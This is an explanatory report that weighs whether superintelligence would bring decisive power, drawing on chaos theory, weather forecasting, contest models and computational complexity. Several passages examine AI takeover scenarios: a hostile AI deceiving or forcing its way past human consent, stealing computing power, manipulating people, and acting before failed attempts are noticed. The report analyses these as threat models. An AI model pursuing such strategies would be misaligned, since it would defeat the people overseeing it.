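# Limits of intelligence as a source of decisive power

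## The argument from intelligence to power, and the kinds of limit it may meet

Arguments that advanced AI is dangerous often rest on the claim that intelligence brings power. On this reasoning, humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent, so a machine far more intelligent than humans could dominate them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented it to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Critics doubt that power keeps growing with intelligence. They point out that the world is partly unpredictable, that experiments take time, that factories and laboratories rely on much unwritten know-how, and that much of human strength belongs to groups rather than individuals.

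In this report, a *superintelligence* is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. *Decisive power*, which Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", is enough advantage to prevail over everyone else combined. The *returns to intelligence* are what an agent gains from each further increase in intelligence while its other resources stay fixed. Most of the dispute is about how quickly those returns shrink, and whether it matters if they do.

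### The argument in steps

Written out so that a reader can check each part, the argument goes:

1. Machines can become far more intelligent than any human.
2. When two sides compete, the much more intelligent side nearly always wins.
3. A large enough lead in intelligence makes up for a poor starting position, because an intelligent agent can turn the little it has into money, allies, information and better technology.
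4. So a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with humanity's could gain decisive power, even if it began with few resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the first step in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, by arguing that human brains are nowhere near the limits that physics sets and that machines could approach those limits. They defend the second step with history, arguing that groups with fairly small leads in science, technology and planning, such as the Spanish conquistadors, have repeatedly come to dominate others whose brains were much the same. This evidence also counts against the second step, because if the brains were much the same, the winners' edge lay largely in equipment, organisation and inherited knowledge, which an AI with few resources would still have to acquire. The book's sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", addresses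 the third step. According to the website's *Resources for Chapter 6*, it discusses how an AI could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer.

The third step is also where Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, finds the least support. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) grants that intelligence helps an agent gain power, but notes that money, social standing, allies and a reputation for honesty do too. Grace knows of no reason to think that a lead in intelligence must eventually outweigh a deficit in all of those. The full case for catastrophe also needs the premises that AI systems will pursue goals of their own and that those goals will be bad for people. Neither premise bears on the returns to intelligence, so both can be set aside here.

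### A definition that lets the argument fail

If "intelligent" means "good at winning", the second step is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Some standard definitions come close to this. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, defined intelligence in a 2008 dissertation as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as worded in Manning's *Safe Superintelligence*. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a formula that scores an agent by its average performance over every task a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on simpler tasks. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, concedes that a definition of this kind would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

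Defining *superintelligence* by achievement has a similar effect. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines it as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A single such system may consist of millions of instances. Anything that met this definition would plainly be formidable, which makes the second step of the argument easier to believe but the first step harder, because it now requires showing that machines will reach that level.

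In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is bringing about the outcomes one prefers. Prediction can be measured objectively, because a forecaster scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened does best by reporting the probabilities it believes. Steering has no such neutral measure, because a judge must first know what the agent wants, and two generals of equal skill may want opposite things. The steering half of the definition, unlike the prediction half, is circular if the only evidence of skill is that the agent got what it wanted.

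If intelligence is to explain the result of a contest, it has to be measured outside that contest. Here *intelligence* means skill at learning, predicting, reasoning and planning, apart from any resources and authority an agent holds. *Power* means the capacity to bring about outcomes, against opposition if need be, by any mix of intelligence, money, weapons, authority and allies. An examiner can test intelligence with unfamiliar puzzles or sealed forecasts before any struggle begins. The AI researcher François Chollet has long worked towards such a measure. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) sought a definition that would allow comparisons between two systems and between systems and people. It settled on what ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* summarises as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks", on which an agent that owns nothing could rate very highly.

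The ability to learn can also exist without the ability to perform, and vice versa. AI Prospects' *Why intelligence isn't a thing* gives the examples of a child, who has few skills but learns quickly, and an expert with amnesia, who performs superbly but learns nothing new. An AI system that already knows most of what people have published may have less need to learn quickly than a person, until it meets a situation that nobody has written about.

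### Quality, speed and copies

Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine could surpass human minds. It could think better thoughts, think the same thoughts faster, or consist of a great many minds working together. Each of the three runs into different obstacles.

Speed is the easiest to quantify. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if reproducing one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence. They present this as what physics permits, not as a forecast for any particular design. At that rate, a machine would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes, during which a bacterial culture would hardly change.

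In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate it would grow ten billion times in another decade, so for every AI instance running now there could be more instances than there are people. Each copy also keeps everything the original has learned, so an AI developer could get a thousand surgeons by training one, while a human organisation has to train each of them.

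In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no better than skilled humans could still prevail if they came to rival civilisation in population and resources. This version drops the first step of the argument but requires many copies, which need chips, electricity and buildings that somebody already owns. An AI with few resources therefore starts with few copies. Numbers help a system that people have already deployed on a large scale, or one that has stolen a lot of computing power, much more than they help the weak starter in step 3.

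### Ceilings, bottlenecks and rivals

People who say that intelligence "runs out" may mean any of three things. A *ceiling* is a level of performance on a task that no amount of intelligence can exceed. A *bottleneck* is another input that the result depends on, such as time, data, materials or consent. Finally, an agent's gains may give it little advantage because its *rivals* have the same tools.

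The standard example of a ceiling is noughts and crosses, in which two competent players always draw. Grace also gives the example of a fork. Most of its value lies in having a handle and prongs, so even an unlimited intelligence could improve it by only a few per cent. Some ceilings exist because a task is hard rather than easy. In chaotic systems, for example, tiny differences at the start grow until long-range prediction fails. Grace guesses that people are well short of the ceiling in most of the domains that matter, but regards the question as open.

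Bottlenecks are Amodei's main subject. Amodei borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns: an air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. The same question applies to intelligence, namely which other factors become scarce once intelligence is abundant. Amodei lists five:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
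- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. Greater intelligence might not help much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors compound exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly.
- **Constraints from humans.** Clinical trials have legal requirements, people are slow to change their habits, and governments behave as they do.
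- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information costs a minimum of energy.

This report treats physical laws and intrinsic complexity as ceilings and the other three limits as bottlenecks, which, unlike ceilings, can loosen. Amodei expects intelligence to be heavily constrained at first but increasingly to find ways around the constraints, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. A critic in the discussion thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks even this is too cautious, and asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks would withstand many times the intellectual labour that civilisation has ever spent on any topic.

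Amodei wrote the list to estimate how fast a well-behaved AI could cure diseases and raise incomes. One item on it, the need for human consent, works differently in a conflict. Amodei notes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people. A hostile AI would have no such scruple and would not wait for an ethics committee's approval. It would still need people to sell it things, carry out its instructions and refrain from switching it off. Human consent would therefore still be a bottleneck in a takeover, though deception or force might get past it.

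Physical limits are also less informative than they seem. Genewein and colleagues compile their own list of limits on superintelligent systems, adding ones from logic and the theory of computation, but observe that such limits do not easily show whether a concrete feat, such as "curing" ageing, is possible. Many of the computational limits apply to the worst case, and good approximate answers often take far less computation.

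The last kind of limit comes from the AI tools available to other people, rather than from the task itself. Grace argues that an advanced AI agent should be compared with a human who has the best AI tools of the day. An AI artist would work much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had image generators. In an adversarial setting, the gains may cancel out. If superb virtual prosecutors face superb virtual defence lawyers, for example, the conviction rate may stay the same. How far this protects people depends on who controls the tools and whether the AI systems working for humans continue to do so. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky considers the objection that there would be a "balance of power" among many AI owners. If their systems stopped working for them, this would be a balance among AI systems, in which humans may have little weight.

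### Chollet's bound and Smith's reply

Grace and Amodei place the limits mostly in tasks and circumstances, but Chollet places one in intelligence itself. In March 2026 posts that Noah Smith (2026) quotes on the blog *Noahpinion*, Chollet called it a misconception to treat intelligence as an unbounded quantity like height. Intelligence, Chollet wrote, is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". It converts experience into skill, so a more intelligent agent gets more ability out of the same evidence. Since a body of evidence contains only so much information, there is a best possible rate of conversion. On this view, getting smarter is like making a ball rounder, and past a certain point further improvement makes little difference.

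Chollet acknowledged that individual humans are not quite at the bound, and that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But Chollet argued that people can also get most of these advantages from external tools.

It is hard to dispute that intelligence has some bound. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which learns from data as efficiently as anything can, on average over all computable environments. The claim that humans are already close to the bound is weaker. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and Chollet's posts, as Smith quotes them, don't measure how far a person is from the ideal.

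The programmer Alex Towell disputes the point about tools in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Towell observes that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still compare only about seven at a time and so misses any pattern visible only across all 500. Towell's example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem that had defeated researchers with supercomputers for decades. AlphaFold supports the point about notebooks, but it is weaker evidence against tools in general because it is itself a tool that biologists now use. It does show that a machine can find structure in data that people missed with all their earlier aids, so it is risky to infer from human performance that little remains to find.

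The economist Smith proposed much the same hypothesis as Chollet a year earlier and still thinks it may be right, but argues that machines would nonetheless gain a great deal from being computers. They can multiply, because anyone with capital can build another data centre, whereas the number of human minds depends on birth rates. They can use readings from sensors throughout a factory to improve a process that no single employee fully understands. They can also hold enough data in memory at once to exploit what Smith calls "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain to a colleague. Smith bases this idea on human language, which large language models learned to produce fluently after decades of searching for simple rules had failed. Smith says it is conjecture that economies or turbulent air obey such laws.

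If Smith is right, AI would still have most of its practical effect despite a limit on quality. But Smith is writing about productivity, and those gains go first to whoever owns the data centres, robots and sensors. They add to an AI's own power only if it comes to control those assets.

### Output and contests

Two small calculations show why people who agree about diminishing returns can still disagree about danger. The first is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to estimate what a machine gains when engineers speed up only part of its work. If a fraction *p* of a project's time goes on thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

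1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 20 of them spent thinking and 80 spent waiting for experiments, deliveries and permits. Thinking ten times faster would cut the 20 weeks to 2 and the whole project to 82. Even infinitely fast thinking would only cut the project to 80 weeks, an overall speed-up of 1.25 times. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives a simpler example, in which research consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids. If AI automates the summaries, somebody still has to do the pipetting.

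The formula takes the other 80 weeks as given. Better thinking, unlike faster thinking, may shorten them, because a better scientist may need fewer experiments. If good judgement halved the waiting, the same project with instant thinking would take 40 weeks, a speed-up of 2.5 times. The limit depends just as much on the share of time spent thinking. Where that share is 99%, as it may be in pure mathematics, the limit is a hundredfold speed-up.

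Amdahl's law is about output. A contest is about being ahead of someone, and economists who study lobbying, lawsuits and wars often describe it with a formula that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. If the two sides have effective strengths *x* and *y*, the first side wins with probability

*x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*).

The exponent *r* measures how reliably the stronger side wins. At *r* = 0, each side has an even chance regardless of strength, and luck matters less as *r* rises. A side twice as strong as its opponent wins 67% of the time at *r* = 1 and 97% at *r* = 5.

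| Strength relative to the opponent | *r* = 1 | *r* = 5 | *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (rivals with the same tools) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 times (the Amdahl limit above) | 56% | 75% | 90% |
| 2 times | 67% | 97% | 99.9% |
| One fifth (twice the skill, a tenth of the resources) | 17% | 0.03% | below 0.001% |

The argument in steps leaves out the fact that a steep contest magnifies every difference, including the weaker side's shortage of money, hardware and allies. The last row illustrates this with the crude assumption that strength is skill multiplied by resources. An AI that starts with a tenth of its opponent's resources then needs ten times the skill to be equally strong, and the higher *r* is, the greater its disadvantage if it falls short.

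"Twice the skill" is a simplification. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that general intelligence does not reduce to a single linear quantity, and that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman ability in some areas with surprising errors in others. An opponent who can choose where to compete will look for the areas where the system makes errors.

A takeover would probably involve more than one contest. If it required ten victories in a row, a side with a 97% chance in each would win all ten 74% of the time, and a side with a 67% chance less than 2% of the time. If instead one success were enough and failures had no consequences, a side with even a 17% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in ten tries about 84% of the time. The odds of a takeover therefore depend heavily on whether people would notice a failed attempt and respond to it.

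Grace observes that in competitive tasks, the value of doing better does not tail off while the opponent is still competing, because the result depends on who is better. Greater intelligence can therefore decide a contest even when its returns in output diminish sharply. Suppose an agent needs sixteen times the intelligence to double its effective strength. That is a small gain in output for such a large increase in intelligence, but in a contest with *r* = 5 against an opponent with otherwise equal resources, the agent would still win 97 times in 100.

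## Weather and pinball: prediction in chaotic systems

Predicting a chaotic system is the best-understood example of a task whose difficulty limits what intelligence can achieve. Small differences in the system's starting state grow exponentially, even if chance plays no part. This is called *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*. Nobody can measure the starting state perfectly, so the error in every forecast grows exponentially too.

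If the error at the start is *e*₀, then after a time *t* it has grown to roughly *e*₀ × exp(*λt*). The number *λ*, known as the Lyapunov exponent, measures how strongly the system amplifies errors. A forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some size Δ, and solving for the time when that happens gives the prediction horizon:

*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(Δ/*e*₀).

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount of time. If the first adds a day, so does the tenth. A more intelligent forecaster can reduce *e*₀ by designing better instruments or making better use of their readings, but *λ* is a property of the system.

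*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates the formula with an object whose position each second is the square of its last position, minus 1.9. Measuring the starting position to a ten-billionth of a metre allows useful predictions for 49 seconds. Measuring it a million times more precisely extends this to 74 seconds. Even measuring it to the Planck length, which the paper takes as the smallest measurable distance, allows useful predictions for only about three times the original 49 seconds. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. The claim about prediction is sound for chaotic systems, but the claim about planning holds only if good plans need such predictions.

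### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts analyzed a simplified pinball table on which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. The player wants to keep the ball between the disks as long as possible.

Suppose the ball strikes a disk of radius *R*, and its path is off-centre by a distance *b*. If *θ* is the angle of the point of impact, then *b* = *R* sin *θ*. A second ball whose path differs by a tiny distance d*b* hits the disk at an angle that differs by d*θ* = d*b*/(*R* cos *θ*). Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave in directions that differ by 2d*θ*. When they have crossed the gap to the next disk, which is at least *L* wide, they are at least 2*L*d*θ* apart. Since cos *θ* is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2*L*/*R*. For disks with a radius of 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, that is a factor of five.

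An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to 5¹² times that size after 12 bounces, or 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Measuring the ball's position five times more precisely would add one predictable bounce, but quantum mechanics limits this, because fixing the position more tightly makes the velocity less certain. By the same arithmetic, a launcher accurate to a millimetre gives about two predictable bounces, and making it ten million times more accurate adds only ten more.

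In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude that chaos provably limits some abilities, however intelligent the agent. They acknowledge that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the details are not, though in some systems the statistics also shift unpredictably. They add that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed, and that many of the systems people care about are too messy for anyone to prove that they are chaotic.

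Pinball shows that a limit on prediction need not limit performance. Heninger notes that professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They mostly avoid the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic. Heninger nevertheless argues that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan to do consistently well. The professionals are evidence against this, because they do consistently well by playing in a way that doesn't require such predictions.

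### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is a better test, because forecasters check their predictions every day and scientists have tried to measure how far ahead prediction is possible. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz is famous for a three-equation model of chaos from 1963. The physicist Tim Palmer explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that Lorenz's less famous 1969 paper describes a much stricter limit. In the 1963 model, as in idealised pinball without quantum mechanics, one can forecast as far ahead as one likes if the starting error is small enough. But the atmosphere has motions of many sizes. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm system double about every three days, errors in its individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies within those clouds double faster still. Measuring finer detail therefore means dealing with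 errors that grow more quickly.

Palmer gives a worked example. Suppose a computer model makes good forecasts for seven days, and its builders halve the size of its grid boxes. If errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. Halving the boxes again adds half as much, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Even an infinitely fine grid would only double the original range. Returns here have a finite total, whereas the logarithmic formula gives poor returns that add up without limit.

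The limit on useful weather forecasts is uncertain. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit to a 1966 study of an early atmospheric model in which errors doubled every five days. Among the later estimates they cite, one found that cutting errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of their current size would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Others put the limit at 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of the random errors and preserves some skill for about 23 days.

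Vonich and Hakim then tested the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind forecasting model trained on past weather records. They ran a forecast, compared it with what had happened, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

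The method needs to know the weather it is predicting, so it cannot find these starting states in advance. Vonich and Hakim also fed the adjusted states into a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, where the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Much of the adjustment had evidently compensated for GraphCast's own faults rather than correcting errors in the measurements. Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), supports this reading. When they adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting state, forecasts improved by a similar amount.

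Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly, in which case the atmosphere is more predictable than Lorenz thought. Other researchers consider the AI models unreliable evidence on this point. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested six of these models and found that none reproduced the rapid growth of tiny disturbances in a physically consistent way. In their physics-based simulations, such disturbances still reached the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

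*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motions. The AI models learn the average effect of these motions without inheriting the errors they generate. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the 1-hour version, whose errors grow much more like those of a physical model. The hindsight results match real weather, so they leave the two-week limit open to doubt, but they have not yet led to longer forecasts.

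Hassanzadeh and colleagues also describe a supposed limit that turned out to be wrong. Researchers once argued that forecasting from past records alone would need far too much data, 10³⁰ years of it by one estimate. Today's AI models learned from about 40 years of data. The old estimate applied only to methods that search the archive for a day closely resembling today, but people took it as a limit on any forecasting from past records. Neural networks learn differently.

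### What AI has added to hurricane forecasts

AI has greatly improved forecasts well inside the two-week limit. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company's cyclone model makes three-day forecasts as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones. That improvement would have taken about ten years at the pace of the past two decades. The model produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so forecasters can examine 1,000 possible futures for each storm. In 2025 it helped the US National Hurricane Center warn that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica.

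The model has also beaten human experts at predicting where storms will go. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry gives the 2026 results up to 6 September in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). DeepMind's predictions of storm paths were up to 30% more accurate than the center's official forecasts five days ahead. On storm strength, the model only did about as well as the official forecasts, and the center's own tool for combining several models and correcting their biases did better than both.

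The experts still contributed steadiness, which average accuracy does not capture. DeepMind's predictions for Hurricane Lowell were the most accurate overall, but they jumped about between runs. The official forecast moved steadily and, in the view of former center official James Franklin, settled on the right track sooner. Officials deciding whether to evacuate an island need that steadiness. In an AFP story published by eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, adds that specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, and that physics-based models supplied the baseline on which the AI models trained.

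Better learning yielded a decade's worth of progress on a problem governments had worked on for generations, so human experts had not been close to the best possible forecasts. But the model depended on data that other people had spent decades collecting, and making a five-day forecast 30% better does not make it possible to forecast a month ahead.

### Does chaos defeat long-range strategy?

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, 2022) extends this reasoning from weather to strategy. It argues that companies, economies and countries are chaotic in a loose sense, because they involve many people who are hard to predict. Forecasting errors therefore grow with the time horizon until even a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb, and extra intelligence adds little beyond that point.

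Barak and Edelman ask the reader to imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while AI runs the other entirely. They expect AI engineers to be far better than human ones, because an engineer's work can be judged on its own merits when it is finished. They expect an AI chief executive to have much less of an edge. A chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that lie in a vast tree of moves and countermoves, but in business, events soon occur that no such tree included. Taking over the world would be a long-range project of this kind, perhaps involving new companies, political campaigns in several countries and secret laboratories. If so, humans assisted by short-range AI could hold their own against an AI that attempted it.

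Barak and Edelman rely mostly on an analogy with weather and economic forecasting and on the test scores of Swedish leaders. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts part of the argument but rejects the conclusion. Finding the best rules of thumb for a chaotic system may take great skill, and many things people do badly don't seem inherently unpredictable. Chaos may make a superintelligence's advantage smaller than expected, but Barak and Edelman do not show that it is close to zero, and a small advantage can be enough to win a contest.

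The argument works best against plans that depend on a long chain of precise effects. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, setting off events that end with the AI controlling deadly factories. No intelligence could foresee such a chain. AI Impacts also doubts that an AI could manipulate people by simulating their brains and testing messages on the simulations. When a brain is behaving chaotically, even the best possible simulation would diverge from the original within about a second. An AI might still manipulate people well by using general knowledge of how they tend to respond, as human manipulators do.

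Most plans do not depend on precise predictions. A city can build a sea wall without knowing the date of any storm, and an agent that wants influence in ten years can acquire money, skills and allies that would be useful in almost any future. Choosing plans that work across many futures is a skill, and the mathematics of chaos does not rule out a more intelligent agent being better at it.

Frequent correction helps even more. Suppose a pinball player could reach in after every bounce and return the ball to within a millimetre of its intended path. A head-on bounce would increase the error to about 5 mm, and the player would then reduce it again. The ball could stay between the disks indefinitely, whereas a launch accurate to the atomic scale fails after 12 bounces without corrections. According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system requires the ability to act on whatever the chaos amplifies,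 faster than the errors grow. Its weather example is cloud seeding, which can exert partial control only if the operators adjust it daily.

This weakens Barak and Edelman's distinction between short-range and long-range skill. An AI chief executive could pursue a distant goal by making a good short-range decision, seeing what happened and deciding again. That uses abilities Barak and Edelman already expect AI to have. The human-led firm could do the same with its AI advisers, but it would be slower if every decision had to wait for a person.

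However, a pinball player can correct the ball's path only when they can reach the ball. Similarly, an agent steering a society repeatedly needs up-to-date information and some means of acting on it. Each intervention also gives other people a chance to notice and respond with corrections of their own. Chaos is therefore a greater obstacle to an AI that starts with little access and must rely on a few remote nudges than to one that people have already put in charge of companies, infrastructure or armies.

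## Computational problems that resist extra thinking

Some problems stay hard even when every relevant fact is available, unlike weather forecasts, which fail because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly. A delivery firm may know the distance between each pair of customers but be unable to find the shortest route, because there are too many routes to compare. Computer scientists study how the work of solving a problem grows with its size. They have proved some limits that apply to any reasoner, human or machine, but many of the best-known limits are only conjectures.

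Suppose a computer performs a billion steps a second. Comparing every pair among *n* items takes about *n*² steps, or a hundred-thousandth of a second for 100 items. Trying every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps, or 13 days for 50 choices, 37 years for 60 and about 40 trillion years for 100. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more choices in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

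A problem is *tractable* if some method solves it, even on the hardest inputs, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and *intractable* if no method does. This definition covers methods that nobody has thought of yet, so no amount of ingenuity can make an intractable problem tractable.

Proofs of intractability are rare, however. The standard example of a hard problem is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables makes a logical formula true. Checking a proposed answer is easy, but the obvious way to find one is to try all 2ⁿ combinations. Thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and design are so closely related to satisfiability that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but *ETH is Dead,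 Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) still treats this belief, written P ≠ NP, as an assumption.

### Planning, chess and 35 options per step

Planning is hard even in a very simple world. In 1994 the computer scientist Tom Bylander studied worlds made up of true-or-false facts, where each action changes a few of them. Bylander proved that deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a given goal is at least as hard as satisfiability, and probably harder. One reason is that the shortest plan can be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, even a perfect player needs at least 18 billion billion moves to move 64 disks.

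In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect chess play on an *n* by *n* board takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*, provided the rules set no limit on the length of a game. Their proof relies on no unproved assumption. Because the theorem concerns only how the work grows with the size of the board, it does not establish how hard chess is on the ordinary eight-by-eight board.

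The ordinary game is hard enough in practice. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every sequence of *d* moves must consider 35ᵈ positions. With enough computing power for *N* positions, it can look ahead

*d* = ln *N* / ln 35

moves. A thousand times more computation adds ln 1000 / ln 35 = 1.94 moves, or roughly one more turn for each player. A million times more adds about four moves.

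This formula has the same logarithmic shape as the one for predicting a chaotic system. But a planner can choose not to examine all 35 options, whereas a forecaster cannot change how fast errors grow in the atmosphere. If good judgement narrows the options to three at each move, looking ten moves ahead means examining 59,049 positions instead of 2.8 million billion. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero beat Stockfish, another chess program, in a 1,000-game match while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. However, a planner that ignores most moves may miss the best one.

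### Hard problems still reward skill

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites both chaos and these exponentially growing trees of options as reasons to expect little from superintelligent planning. To test the second reason, the paper had Stockfish search 100 chess positions, repeatedly doubling the search limit, and compared its chosen moves with the three best moves from a four-hour search of 17 billion positions. Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling changed Stockfish's choice only 5% of the time. A search of 8 million positions was as likely to find one of those three moves as a search of a billion.

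Those are steeply diminishing returns to computation, but the experiment only compares Stockfish with a slower Stockfish. If the program misjudges some kind of position at every depth, the four-hour search will repeat the mistake. The paper also concedes that a player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of the time.

Greater intelligence can still give an advantage when a problem is too hard to solve perfectly, because the opponent faces the same difficulty. Neither chess player can calculate perfect play, so the one who makes better imperfect choices wins. A hard game therefore leaves more room for skill than an easy one such as noughts and crosses.

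The room for improvement depends on how close people already are to the best possible result, and the travelling salesman problem shows that they can be very close even when a problem is intractable. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion trips. Brunner and colleagues list a result showing that, if satisfiability is about as hard as researchers now assume, the work of finding the exact answer for *n* cities must grow almost as fast as 2 to the power √*n*, even when the cities are points on a flat map. For a million cities, that is 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

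Finding a good route takes much less computation than finding the shortest one. In 1976 Nicos Christofides found a fast method whose route is never more than 50% longer than the shortest, as long as detours are never shorter than direct trips. Simple rules that repeatedly swap parts of a route usually get within a few per cent of the shortest length. For a map of 1.9 million of the world's towns and cities, Keld Helsgaun's program found a route at most 0.05% longer than the best possible. Few delivery firms would pay much to remove so small an excess. Because approximate answers are this good, a superintelligence would have almost no advantage at this task over a person with ordinary software, even if it could find the shortest route.

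Intractability also describes a problem's hardest inputs, and the inputs that arise in practice are often easier. Checking computer chips, for example, produces satisfiability problems with millions of variables, which programs routinely solve because the formulas have a regular structure that random ones lack.

Some problems are hard even to approximate. One example is satisfying as many conditions as possible in a formula where each condition involves three variables. Setting the variables by tossing coins satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a larger share, even for formulas whose conditions can all be satisfied. On the worst formulas of this kind, a superintelligence might do little better than tossing coins.

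### Two assumed barriers fall

Computer scientists also make assumptions about how fast tractable problems can be solved. One such problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. Another, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network, such as towns on a road map. The textbook method for this takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. Decades of work had sped up both methods without lowering the exponents. Researchers came to assume that the exponents could not fall, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

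In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted both assumptions. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

The algorithm relies on earlier work that showed how to turn both problems into a question about multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer matter. Researchers meant this as evidence that the multiplication question was hard, but it also implied that answering that question quickly would make both problems easier. The new algorithm takes a multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the branches of the calculation that contribute only to unwanted entries.

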